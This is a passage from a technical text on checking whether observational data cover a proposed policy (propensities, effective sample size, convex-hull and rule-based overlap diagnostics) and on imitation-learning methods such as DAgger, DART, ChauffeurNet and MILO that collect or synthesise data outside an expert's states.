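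The slope limit also has no meaning without a measure of distance. In the Yahoo data, each feature runs from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1 allows two visitors at opposite ends of a single feature to have any click rates. If an analyst put Ditch at distance 10 from Centre instead of 2, a slope limit of 0.4 would no longer guarantee any reward there, and the lower bound would fall from 71.0 to 63.8. When each case has many measurements, most cases are far apart and the bounds become loose. Outcomes can also differ sharply between two categories that count as close.

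Data from the same source can show that a limit is too low, but never that it is high enough. For any reward function that satisfies the limit, there is another that has the same values on the support but drops sharply at some distance outside it. This second function breaks the limit and produces exactly the same recordings. Holding out some of the data, as Pfister and Bühlmann did, tests whether a limit that holds in one recorded range also holds in another, but the reward could still drop sharply outside all the recorded ranges.

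## Checking whether the data cover a proposed policy

Before estimating a policy's value, an analyst needs to know which of its actions the data cover. Several diagnostics require only the proposed policy and the recorded states and actions, but many studies skip this check. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* found that 54 studies (68 per cent) never mentioned positivity, five mentioned it without checking it, and only 20 (25 per cent) reported a check.

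### Propensities and importance weights

The simplest diagnostic uses estimated propensities. The analyst trains a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, then looks up the probability it gives to the new policy's action in each recorded state. Values near zero suggest poor coverage. However, Porter (2011) notes in *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators* that they do not show how far wrong a resulting estimate would be.

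Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) warn in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* that the fitted probabilities can vary substantially with the choice of model. A classifier also gives probabilities for states unlike any in the recordings, so those states can look covered when they aren't.

For a task with several steps, the analyst can combine the propensities into an *importance weight* for each run, the ratio used in inverse probability weighting. Suppose an expert chooses B with probability 0.1 at every step, and the new policy always chooses B. A run of five steps matches the new policy only if the expert chose B five times in a row, which has probability

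$$0.1^5=0.00001,$$

or one in 100,000. A matching run has a weight of 100,000 and every other run has a weight of 0. With 10,000 recorded runs, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them matches, and the weighted estimate is then 0. If exactly one matches, the estimate is ten times that run's reward. Positivity holds at every step in this example, so the violation is practical.

### Effective sample size

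The *effective sample size* turns the weights into a single number. If run $i$ has weight $w_i$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the actual number of runs if all the weights are equal, and 1 if one run has all the weight. For the policy that always chooses B, it equals the number of matching runs.

A less extreme policy also loses most of the data. If the new policy chooses between A and B by tossing a coin, the effective sample size for one step is about

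$$\frac{1}{0.5^2/0.1+0.5^2/0.9}=0.36$$

of the actual one. Over five steps the share is $0.36^5$, or 0.6 per cent, so 10,000 runs are worth about 60.

The effective sample size can be large even when the data do not cover the policy. Suppose a stroke registry lists 900 patients who arrived within 24 hours, half of whom received thrombolysis, and 100 who arrived later, none of whom did. To evaluate thrombolysis for everyone, the analyst gives each of the 450 treated patients a weight of 2 and all the others a weight of 0. The effective sample size is 450, but all of those patients arrived within 24 hours, so the data do not show how thrombolysis would affect later arrivals.

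The average weight reveals the gap here. It would be about 1 if the data covered the whole policy, but it is 0.9, and the missing 0.1 is the share of late arrivals. This check requires accurate propensities. It also fails if the analyst rescales the weights to average 1, as some estimators do.

### The convex hull and distance from the data

King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, check whether a proposed case lies among the recorded ones. They use the *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains all the data. For one measurement, this is the range from the lowest value to the highest. For two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A case $x$ is inside the hull of the records $x_1,\dots,x_n$ if there are numbers $\lambda_i$ such that

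$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i x_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i=1.$$

A linear program can determine whether such numbers exist. Constructing the hull would be impractical, because with $n$ records and $k$ variables it can have on the order of $n^{k/2}$ faces, which is $10^{15}$ for 1,000 records and ten variables. King and Zeng's method avoids constructing the hull and takes seconds.

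To test a policy, the analyst replaces the action in each record with the one the policy would take and checks whether the altered record is inside the convex hull of the data. King and Zeng did this with 5,814 records of countries in particular years, turning every full democracy into an autocracy and every autocracy into a full democracy. Only 28.4 per cent of the altered records were inside the hull. An autocratic Poland in 1990 was inside, but an autocratic Canada in 1996 was not.

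The convex hull of the data can contain large empty regions. If a car's recorded positions are clustered near both edges of a lane, the middle is inside the hull even though the car was never there. King and Zeng therefore also measure the distance between the proposed case and each record. For each variable, they divide the difference between the two by the variable's range, then average across variables. About a quarter of the records were within 0.1 of a fully democratic Hungary in 1989, but almost none were that close to a fully democratic Saudi Arabia in 1996.

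Two models that agree at the centre of the data can make increasingly different predictions farther away. If their slopes never exceed $L_1$ and $L_2$, respectively, their predictions at distance $d$ from the centre can differ by up to $(L_1+L_2)d$. Both models may fit the data equally well, in which case we can't use the fit to choose between their predictions.

The hull test can also be too strict. If every variable is yes-or-no, each combination of values is a corner of a cube, and no corner lies in the hull of the others. Any new combination therefore fails the test, even if it differs from thousands of records in only one variable.

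### Simulating an estimator's bias

Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, use a *parametric bootstrap* to judge how much poor coverage distorts an estimate. The analyst fits a model of the expert's choices and a model of the outcomes, then uses them to simulate many datasets of the original size. Because the true answer is known in the simulation, the analyst can estimate the bias by applying the estimator to each dataset, averaging the results and subtracting the true answer. Porter treats the estimated bias as a warning sign if it is at least as large as the standard error, or if correcting for it would change the conclusion.

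One of Porter's examples covers 401 changes of HIV treatment and two mutations that might make the virus resistant to a drug. The table gives each mutation's estimated effect on the change in log viral load.

| Share of cases with the mutation | Estimated effect | Standard error | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| 1% | 2.85 | 0.14 | −0.37 |

The second effect depends on about four cases, although it looks large and precise. The estimated bias is more than twice the standard error. When Porter recalculated the standard error by resampling the actual records, it rose from 0.14 to 2.77, so the data contained almost no information about the rarer mutation.

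The method usually underestimates the bias. In one of Porter's simulations, with 200 records and a treatment that almost coincided with one patient characteristic, it detected between 31 and 35 per cent of the true bias for three estimators and 58 per cent for a fourth. When an automatic procedure chose the models' variables, it dropped the characteristic that caused the problem, so the simulated data had better coverage than the real data. The method then detected less than a tenth of the bias for two of the estimators.

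The method can miss a structural violation entirely. Suppose the outcome model extends a straight line into a region without data. The simulated outcomes there lie on that line, so an estimator that fits a straight line recovers them correctly and appears unbiased, whatever the real outcomes would be. Porter therefore recommends also applying the method to a weighted estimator, which cannot extrapolate in this way.

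### Describing the uncovered cases

To decide whether a result applies to a new patient, a doctor needs a description of the cases the data cover. *Positivity Regression Trees* (PoRT) search for subgroups that rarely or never receive a treatment. As Chatton and colleagues explain, the algorithm first builds a decision tree for each patient characteristic, splitting patients into groups with different treatment rates. It reports every group that exceeds a minimum size and has a treatment rate below a chosen threshold. It then sets aside the characteristics that produced such groups and repeats the process with pairs of the remaining characteristics, then triples, up to a chosen limit.

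Chatton and colleagues applied PoRT to a survey of 6,224 students to check whether students of every kind had some chance of being highly religious, whether or not they had experienced violence in childhood. PoRT found 14 subgroups below the threshold, 13 of them among the 1,175 students who had experienced violence. One contained 12 students in their late twenties whose fathers had an above-average education, none of whom was highly religious. Chatton and colleagues concluded that such gaps were probably due to chance, since parents' education does not prevent anyone from being religious.

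PoRT can also miss gaps. It does not examine combinations of characteristics larger than the chosen limit, and once it sets a characteristic aside, it stops looking for gaps that combine that characteristic with another. A sequential form, sPoRT, extends the method to treatments given at several times. Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, note that both forms were designed for yes-or-no treatments.

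Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart (2021), in *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing*, instead divide the propensities into 100 bins and look for bins that contain only treated or only untreated cases. A statistical test removes bins that could lack one of the two groups by chance, and a decision tree describes the cases in the remaining bins. They tested the method on data from a company's email campaign, after deleting one segment of customers from the group that had received the email. The method recovered the rule they had used to delete the segment. However, a bin can mix covered and uncovered cases if the classifier gives them similar propensities.

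#### OverRule

*Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (Oberst, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) introduces OverRule, a three-step method that describes the cases the data cover with short logical rules, such as "under 30 and female, or married".

1. Find a rule that describes the smallest region containing at least a chosen share $\alpha$ of the records. To do this, the algorithm scatters artificial points evenly over all possible states and looks for a rule that includes enough real records and as few artificial points as possible.
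2. Estimate the propensities within this region and mark the records where every treatment has a propensity above a threshold $\epsilon$.
3. Find a second rule that describes the marked records. The covered cases are those that satisfy both rules.

The first rule excludes states unlike any in the data, where a fitted propensity would be meaningless. The second excludes states that resemble those in the data but where the expert never tried one of the treatments.

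To evaluate a particular policy $\pi$, the second rule needs to consider only the treatments that the policy might use. It then describes the set

$$\mathcal{B}^{\epsilon}(\pi)=\{x:\ \Pr(A=a\mid x)>\epsilon\ \text{ for every } a \text{ with } \pi(a\mid x)>0\}.$$

In the stroke registry, this set excludes late arrivals if the policy is to give everyone thrombolysis. If the policy is to give it only within 24 hours, late arrivals can stay in the set, because the policy leaves them untreated, as the doctors did.

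OverRule can discard up to a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the records as outliers. For a driving policy, these may include the few recordings of near-accidents. Its rules are also approximate, so some cases that the data don't cover may satisfy them.

### Continuous actions

For continuous actions, where exact matches are rare, Ring and Schomaker count nearby records, giving less weight to those further away. The analyst first chooses a *half-distance* $h$, the distance at which a record is half as informative as an exact match. In the simplest case, with one variable and records at distances $d_1,\dots,d_n$ from the proposed case, the number of *effective data points* is

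$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}2^{-(d_j/h)^2}.$$

With several variables, each has its own half-distance. As a rule of thumb, Ring and Schomaker suggest one standard deviation for state variables and half a standard deviation for the action. The analyst can repeat the calculation for every record to find which cases lack support, and can compare several policies this way before choosing an estimator.

In one simulation, two groups of patients received completely different ranges of doses. The count was close to zero at every dose, and both estimators were far from the truth. When the two ranges barely overlapped, the count was still low, but one estimator did well because its assumptions about the shape of the relationship happened to be correct. A low count therefore means that an estimate depends on such assumptions, but the estimate can still be accurate.

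A high count can also be misleading. Suppose an expert always steers at 0 degrees in a certain state, and the half-distance is 1 degree.

| Proposed angle | Effective data points from 1,000 records | Effective data points from 1,000,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 500 | 500,000 |
| 2° | 62.5 | 62,500 |
| 3° | 2.0 | 1,953 |
| 4° | 0.02 | 15.3 |

Each copy of the same action raises the count because choosing this half-distance already means assuming that steering at 0 degrees is informative about steering at 4 degrees.

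### Deterministic experts

A clone's predictions are estimates of the expert's propensities, so a clone that predicts the expert well is evidence of poor overlap. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows this for a choice between two actions. If both actions always have a propensity of at least $\eta$, no classifier can predict more than a share $1-\eta$ of the choices correctly. So if a clone predicts 99 per cent of the expert's choices correctly, one action must have a propensity of 1 per cent or less in some states.

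If the expert is deterministic, action overlap fails for any policy that chooses a different action from the expert in a visited state. A policy that steers half a degree further left and one that drives into a ditch both fail this check, so it does not help choose between them.

A more useful check is whether the new policy would visit states close to the recorded ones. The data alone are not enough to determine this, because the states the policy visits depend on the effects of untried actions.

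Checks on actions also cover only recorded states, so in the lane example a policy that always takes action A in Centre passes them all, regardless of what it would do at Edge. To learn which states a policy reaches, a developer needs either a reliable model of the environment or trial runs, perhaps with a novelty detector to flag unfamiliar states.

### Images, text and other detailed states

Overlap becomes harder to achieve as the description of each state includes more measurements. *Strict overlap* requires every propensity to be between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ for some fixed $\eta$ above zero. Many standard methods need it to guarantee that their error shrinks at the usual rate as data accumulate. But measurements that each weakly predict the expert's choice can together predict it strongly. If 50 independent measurements each multiply the odds of B by 1.1, together they multiply them by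 about 117.

D'Amour and colleagues prove that strict overlap limits how much the states where the expert chose A can differ from those where the expert chose B. Let $\mu_A^{(k)}$ and $\mu_B^{(k)}$ be the averages of measurement $k$ in the two groups. With $p$ measurements,

$$\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^{p}\big|\mu_A^{(k)}-\mu_B^{(k)}\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda\,C}{p}}.$$

The number $C$ depends only on $\eta$ and on how often the expert chooses each action. If the expert chooses all actions equally often and $\eta=0.1$, $C$ is about 7.1. $\Lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the measurements' covariance matrix and tends to be large when the measurements are strongly correlated. For independent measurements with a standard deviation of 1, $\Lambda$ is 1 and the limits are as follows.

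| Number of measurements | Largest average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 |

A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 measurements, but neighbouring pixels are correlated, so the limit for images is looser than the table suggests. If a few underlying factors, such as brightness, explain most of the variation, $\Lambda$ can grow as fast as $p$, in which case the limit does not tighten. Even so, an image often makes the expert's choice obvious, as when a pedestrian steps into the road, and one of the actions then has a propensity close to zero. A passage of text can likewise leave only a few plausible next words.

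Overlap can still hold if the expert's choice depends on only a few features of the state. D'Amour and colleagues show that overlap in a summary of those features is then enough for overlap in the full state. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's latent positivity similarly relies on a small number of features. Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2023), in *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, cite Gui and Veitch, who learn a representation of text to estimate effects despite an apparent lack of overlap.

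However, a shorter description can cause confounding. If the summary of a road scene leaves out pedestrians, the data will show drivers both braking and not braking in states that look the same. Braking will then appear to cause near misses, because drivers brake when somebody is in the way. Adding detail makes it more plausible that the data include every common cause of the choice and the outcome, but it also makes overlap less likely.

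### Responding to a failed check

Petersen and colleagues describe the usual responses as a trade-off in which the analyst moves somewhat away from the original question to one that the data can answer.

*Trimming* removes cases with extreme propensities. In the stroke registry, this would leave patients who arrived within 24 hours. The result then applies to a clearly defined group, but no longer to late arrivals. When the remaining group is harder to describe, rules like those from OverRule can help readers judge whether a new case belongs to it.

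Trimming is less useful for a task with many steps, because removing Edge from the analysis does not prevent the car from going there. The analyst can make claims only about runs that stay in covered states, unless a person or another system takes over when the policy leaves those states.

Some analysts keep every case but cap the weights, which makes estimates more stable but biases them. At least 11 of the 43 weighting studies in the intensive-care review did this. In the five-step example, capping the weight of 100,000 at 40 would give a policy with a true value of 5 an expected estimate of 0.002.

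Another response is to drop the patient characteristics that cause the gaps in coverage. This works if those characteristics don't affect the outcome, but Porter warns that the ones that cause the worst gaps are often strong confounders.

An analyst can also restrict the claim to actions the data cover, such as the doses doctors normally prescribe, or report an interval for the part they don't cover. Either choice leaves part of the original question unanswered.

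#### Modified treatment policies

A *modified treatment policy* changes the action the expert would have taken instead of prescribing the same action for everyone. *Non-parametric causal effects based on longitudinal modified treatment policies* (Díaz, Williams and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a policy that requires at least 30 minutes of exercise a day. People who exercise less increase to 30 minutes, and everybody else carries on as before. Estimating the policy's effect therefore doesn't require data on what would happen if a keen runner cut down to 30 minutes.

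Another example raises every dose by a fixed amount $\delta$. At the top of the recorded range, this would always produce a dose that nobody received. *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) describes the same problem at the bottom of the range when a policy lowers every exposure. Díaz and colleagues therefore make an exception. If $u(h)$ is the highest possible dose for a patient with history $h$, the new dose is

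$$d(a,h)=\begin{cases}a+\delta & \text{if } a+\delta\le u(h),\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If doctors prescribe between 10 and 50 milligrams and the increase is 5, a patient on 30 would receive 35, and a patient on 48 would stay on 48 because 53 is above the range. Positivity then requires only that whenever a dose $a$ is possible for a given history $h$, the policy's dose $d(a,h)$ is also possible for that history. The exception keeps doses from exceeding the maximum, but an increase could still produce a dose within the range that doctors never prescribe for that history.

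The result describes a limited change to current practice, so it does not show what would happen if everyone received 50 milligrams. The policy also uses the doctor's intended prescription as an input, so it cannot replace the doctor. With several treatment decisions, the standard version requires a stronger assumption about hidden causes. The data must include every cause that a treatment shares with later treatments or measurements.

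#### Positivity-free policy learning

Zhao and colleagues consider policies that change the odds of treatment. If the data show that a patient with characteristics $x$ receives the treatment with probability $p(x)$, the new policy gives it with probability

$$\pi(x)=\frac{\delta(x)\,p(x)}{\delta(x)\,p(x)+1-p(x)}.$$

The multiplier $\delta(x)$ can differ between patients, and the method searches for the multipliers that give the best average outcome. For example, multiplying the odds by 9 turns a probability of 0.1 into 0.5. If $p(x)$ is 0 or 1, no multiplier changes it. The policy therefore never uses a treatment that has zero probability in the data, and its value is identifiable without the positivity assumption.

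The method cannot reveal the benefits of an untried treatment, and even when a policy's value is identifiable, the estimate may be imprecise. For example, raising an action's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 at each of five steps gives the coin-tossing policy described earlier. For that policy, 10,000 recorded runs give an estimate about as precise as 60 runs of the policy itself would.

If the expert is deterministic, every propensity is 0 or 1, so multiplying the odds changes nothing and the method returns the expert's own policy. A modified treatment policy has the same limitation, because assigning any action other than the expert's in a recorded state would violate positivity.

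## Collecting data where the expert does not go

If an expert never leaves the middle of the lane, the designer has to get examples from the edge some other way. The designer can synthesise them, let the learner drive there and ask the expert what to do, disturb the expert during the recording, or find recordings of worse drivers. Each approach depends on something the designer may not have, such as further access to the expert or a source of those other recordings.

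### Synthetic mistakes

Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem in the 1980s with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van from camera images. The first version, described in *ALVINN* (1989), learned from 1,200 simulated road scenes viewed from many positions. Pomerleau already warned in that paper that a network trained on a real driver would also need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake.

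The next version learned from a real driver. In Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, software shifted each camera image by up to 1.25 metres and rotated it by up to 6 degrees to create 14 extra views of the road from off-centre positions. For each view, a simple steering model calculated how to steer the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

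The labels for the extra views came from geometry. In the lane example, this is like telling the learner that A leads from Edge back to Centre, which is right in world 1 and wrong in world 2. The geometry of a van on a road is well understood, so the risk of wrong labels was small. But synthetic views cover only the variations the designer thinks of. One network learned to follow a dirt road by watching a ditch on its right. When the van drove back with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side.

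*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) applied the idea to about 60 days of expert driving. The network's input was a drawing of the road from above, with other vehicles shown as boxes. With plain imitation, the car handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following, but it could hit a parked vehicle or get stuck behind it. The researchers therefore took recorded trajectories, moved the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre, turned it by up to 60 degrees and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. They gave these examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network would not learn to swerve.

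Some of the altered paths hit other cars or left the road. Bansal and colleagues kept these paths and added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The network could not have learned to avoid collisions from recordings that contained none. In the version they chose for the real car, they dropped the imitation loss with 50% probability on each training example, leaving only the penalties and related losses to guide the network.

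Each version drove 20 simulated approaches to a bend, starting off-centre. The version trained by plain imitation never recovered. All the versions trained on altered paths recovered from the slower half of the starts, and two that put less weight on imitation recovered every time. Passing a parked car was harder. The chosen version hit the car in 10 per cent of tests, and the others hit it in about half, even those trained with altered paths and penalties. The chosen version was also too aggressive behind a slow car, and grazed the edge of the road in two of the 20 tests.

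### Asking the expert about the learner's states

DAgger, the method of Ross and colleagues, replaces the designer's guesses about likely mistakes with the learner's actual ones.

1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy.
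5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In this basic form, the expert's answers do not affect what the car does in step 2. Ross and colleagues also let the expert make some of the decisions in early rounds, when the learner would otherwise spend its time in states that a better policy would never reach.

The guarantee comes from the theory of *online learning*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses a policy and then finds out how well it did. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the loss of policy $\pi$ on the states from round $i$. The policy $\pi_i$ drove in that round, so $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is its loss on its own states. Suitable training methods ensure that, over $N$ rounds, the average of these losses exceeds the loss of the best single policy on all the data, $\varepsilon_N$, by at most an amount $\gamma_N$ that shrinks towards zero. The smallest loss cannot exceed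 the average, so

$$\min_i \ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N.$$

At least one policy therefore does almost as well on the states it visits as the best policy in hindsight does on all the recorded states. As before, $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$, with plenty of data in each, the total cost satisfies

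$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uH\varepsilon_N+O(1).$$

The extra cost grows in proportion to the horizon as long as $u$ does not grow with it. The learner also needs a policy that fits the expert's answers in both unusual and ordinary states, or $\varepsilon_N$ will be large. With only a few runs per round, the proof requires on the order of $u^2H^2$ runs, although Ross and colleagues expect a sharper analysis to reduce this number.

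In a racing game with a track that floats in space, a policy trained only on a human expert's laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., a policy trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further away and the recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger's policies reached such spots in early rounds and learned to escape because the expert supplied the correct actions there.

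#### One label at Edge

A learner that slips to B on 1 per cent of its steps in Centre and plays A everywhere else has a 63 per cent chance ($1-0.99^{99}$) of visiting Edge in a 100-step run. When it does, an expert who knows the road answers "A" in world 1 and "B" in world 2, so a single label is now enough to tell the worlds apart. If the retrained learner follows the label but still slips as often in Centre, its expected loss in world 2 falls from 36.6 steps to 1.0.

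The label comes too late to change the run that produced it. In world 2, the learner plays A at Edge before anyone corrects it, and the car ends up in the ditch.

### Recoverability

The label at Edge is useful because the learner can still recover from there. If both actions at Edge led to the ditch, the learner would still lose 36.6 steps on average, however many times the expert labelled Edge. The learner could reduce that loss only by slipping less often in Centre.

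This condition is called *recoverability*, and in DAgger's guarantee it corresponds to a small $u$. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. Chang, Uehara and colleagues note in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (2021) that interactive methods are then not proven to avoid the problem. In the worst case of Rajaraman and colleagues, where querying the expert gave no advantage over cloning, one mistake can ruin the run in this way.

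The condition is stricter than the lane requires. A slip in Centre loses one step if the expert then takes over, but a wrong action at Edge can lose 98. Since $u$ has to cover the largest loss from a mistake in any state the learner visits, the formal guarantee is weak in both worlds. The retrained learner still does well because its only mistakes are slips in Centre.

### Disturbing the expert

Letting a half-trained policy take control can be dangerous, and labelling the states it visits afterwards is tedious. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) keeps the expert in control and adds noise to the expert's commands. The expert then has to correct the resulting errors, so the recordings include those corrections.

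The noise should resemble the mistakes the learner will make. DART first records some demonstrations, trains a policy $\hat\pi$ and compares its commands with the expert's. For continuous commands, it gives the noise the covariance

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1H\,E\sum_{t}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\top},$$

then scales it to the total error expected of the final policy. If the learner tends to misjudge one joint of a robot arm, that joint gets most of the noise. With discrete actions, the noise replaces the expert's action as often as the learner disagrees with the expert.

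The table applies this to world 2, with a 1 per cent slip rate, 100 steps and an expert who knows the road. In the third row, noise swaps A and B on 1 per cent of steps, including those at Edge.

| Who drives | Runs with a correct label at Edge | Runs that end in the ditch |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, undisturbed | 0% | 0% |
| Learner, with the expert labelling afterwards | 63% | 63% |
| Expert, with noise | 63% | About 1% |
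| Learner, with a person who always takes over at Edge | 63% | 0% |

Experiments on a simulated humanoid showed a similar difference in risk. The policies DAgger ran during training earned over 80 per cent less reward than the expert, whereas DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5 per cent. The final policies from the two methods performed about equally well.

Laskey and colleagues also had four people teach a real robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle. Each final policy learned from 40 demonstrations, the first ten without noise. Cloning succeeded in 49 per cent of tests. Noise scaled to three times the learner's measured error raised this to 79 per cent, but noise scaled to six times the error gave only 72 per cent, possibly because people found the robot harder to control. The theory behind DART assumes that noise does not change the commands the expert intends,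 which may not hold for a person struggling with a jerky robot.

#### Noise without feedback from the learner

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that a simpler procedure can prevent the exponential growth of errors that Simchowitz and colleagues found with continuous actions, even in systems that are unstable without control. In some runs, the designer adds noise of a fixed size to the expert's commands but records the commands the expert intended. The designer leaves the other runs undisturbed and trains an ordinary clone on all the runs. The expert gives all the demonstrations before training begins.

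The reason is that the learner's errors and the noise both enter the system through the commands. If $\delta_t$ is a small deviation from the expert's path and $e_t$ is the error or noise in the command, then approximately

$$\delta_{t+1}=(A_t+B_tK_t)\,\delta_t+B_te_t.$$

$A_t$ and $B_t$ describe how the next state responds to the current state and command, and $K_t$ describes how the expert's command responds to the state. Noise therefore spreads the recordings most in the directions where the learner's errors would grow most. The learner needs no data in directions that noise cannot reach, because small errors in its commands cannot reach them either.

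The undisturbed runs matter too, because noise pushes the other runs off the expert's path, and a policy trained only on noisy runs can be slightly wrong on the path itself. Zhang and colleagues show that even a policy that fits the noisy data perfectly can still have a squared error of order $C^2\sigma^4$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $C$ limits how sharply the expert's policy curves.

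The proof requires that the expert keep the system stable and that both the expert and the system respond smoothly to small changes. A robot hand that suddenly makes or loses contact with an object violates the smoothness condition.

The two papers report conflicting results for plain noise, which is equally strong in every direction. Laskey and colleagues found that it performed badly and led to unsafe policies. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, it matched more elaborate methods on one running robot and was more reliable than DAgger and DART on a humanoid. The amount of noise may explain the difference, since Laskey and colleagues used the same untuned amount for every robot.

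Some systems may not need extra data. Action chunking reduced drift in the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it can keep errors from compounding if a system is stable without control. Many robot arms meet this condition because a low-level controller keeps the arm close to the position the policy commands. In a simulated tool-hanging task, slightly longer chunks of commands greatly increased the success rate of a policy trained on 100 demonstrations. Adding noise during the demonstrations also helped.

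### Recordings of worse drivers

A company may have a few hours of expert driving and thousands of hours of ordinary driving. Ordinary drivers make mistakes, so their recordings can show what happens after actions the expert never took. MILO, a method by Chang and colleagues, uses such data without rewards or further contact with the expert or the environment.

MILO trains a model of the environment on the larger dataset and estimates how wrong the model might be for each state and action, written $\sigma(s,a)$. It then looks for a policy that, when run in the model, visits the same states and actions as the expert, and it penalises the policy for going where $\sigma(s,a)$ is large. In the lane example, recordings of a poor driver might show that taking A at Edge leads back to Centre. MILO could then choose A at Edge because the expert spends all its time in Centre, even if the poor driver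 usually chose B.

With high probability, the extra cost is at most

$$8H^2\,E_{\text{expert}}\big[\min(\sigma(s,a),1)\big]+2H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|F|/\delta)}{2n_e}},$$

where $n_e$ is the number of expert state-action pairs, $|F|$ is the number of possible cost functions and $\delta$ sets the allowed chance of error. The average in the first term covers only the states and actions the expert visits. The larger dataset therefore has to include what the expert does, but it does not have to cover everything else. With enough of this data the first term becomes negligible, and the bound grows only in proportion to the horizon.

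Data can cover the expert's behaviour without covering Edge. In the lane, recordings of A in Centre alone would meet the condition, because a policy that always plays A there needs no other data. The guarantee also assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. In practice, MILO measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several networks differ, and these predictions can be similar even where there is no training data.

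Chang and colleagues tested MILO on a simulated humanoid with 100 state-action pairs from an expert and a million from a policy whose reward was less than half the expert's. MILO imitated the expert successfully, but behavior cloning failed both on the expert data alone and on the two datasets combined.

*How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a classifier, trained to recognise states like the expert's, instead of the model. The method searches the poorer recordings for actions that led to such states and adds those actions to the cloning data. In the lane, it would select the action that led from Edge to Centre and ignore the one that led to the ditch. It outperformed existing methods on 20 of 21 benchmarks, typically by a factor of two to five. The method assumes that an action leading back to a familiar state is better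 than a random one. This is reasonable for a car at the edge of a lane but would be wrong if the quickest way back crossed oncoming traffic.

### Drawing the learner back to the data

*Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) leaves the data unchanged and trains the policy to return towards the expert's states from nearby ones. Suppose $x$ is a car's distance from the centre of the lane and the steering command $u$ changes it at the rate $\dot x=u$. If the policy near the centre is $u=kx$, a small deviation shrinks when $k$ is negative and grows when $k$ is positive, so Stable-BC adds a penalty on positive $k$ to the usual cloning loss. With several variables, it linearises the system around each recorded state and penalises every eigenvalue with a positive real part, since these correspond to growing deviations.

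If the steering were reversed, with $\dot x=-u$, the safe sign of $k$ would be positive. The method gets the sign right only because the designer supplies an accurate model of how the robot responds to commands. The same kind of model would also be enough to distinguish the two worlds of the lane.

The robot may not know how its surroundings respond. For this case, Mehta and colleagues assume that the surroundings differ from those in the recordings by at most $\epsilon$. After time $t$, the robot's deviation is then at most about

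$$\frac{\lVert A_2\rVert\,\epsilon}{\lVert A_1\rVert}\big(e^{\lVert A_1\rVert t}-1\big),$$

once the effect of its starting position has died away. $A_1$ describes how the robot's own deviation changes, and $A_2$ describes how much its motion responds to the surroundings. If $\lVert A_1\rVert=1$, the factor in brackets is already about 147 at $t=5$. Making $A_2$ smaller tightens the bound, but at zero an air-hockey robot would ignore the puck.

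Stability can also conflict with the task, because a robot that settles in a familiar state and stays there is stable even if it has not finished its work. The cloning loss counteracts this, and the designer has to choose how to balance it against stability. The analysis relies on a linear approximation, so it provides little information about states far from the data.

### Corrections for robots

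DAgger's optional switching between the learner and the expert can feel unnatural to the person controlling the robot. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) reports that this switching makes human control noisier. Newer methods let the person take over only when necessary, or give the person control when the robot is in an unfamiliar state. These methods then add the person's corrections to the training data.

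An attentive supervisor can prevent the crash that DAgger would allow in world 2, but must notice the problem and react within one step. The supervisor's choice of when to intervene also determines which states receive labels. If supervisors intervene only when a failure is obvious, the recordings will contain late rescues and few of the small, early corrections that would have made them unnecessary. Training on the actions just before a takeover also requires care, because a policy that copied them would learn the mistake along with the rescue.

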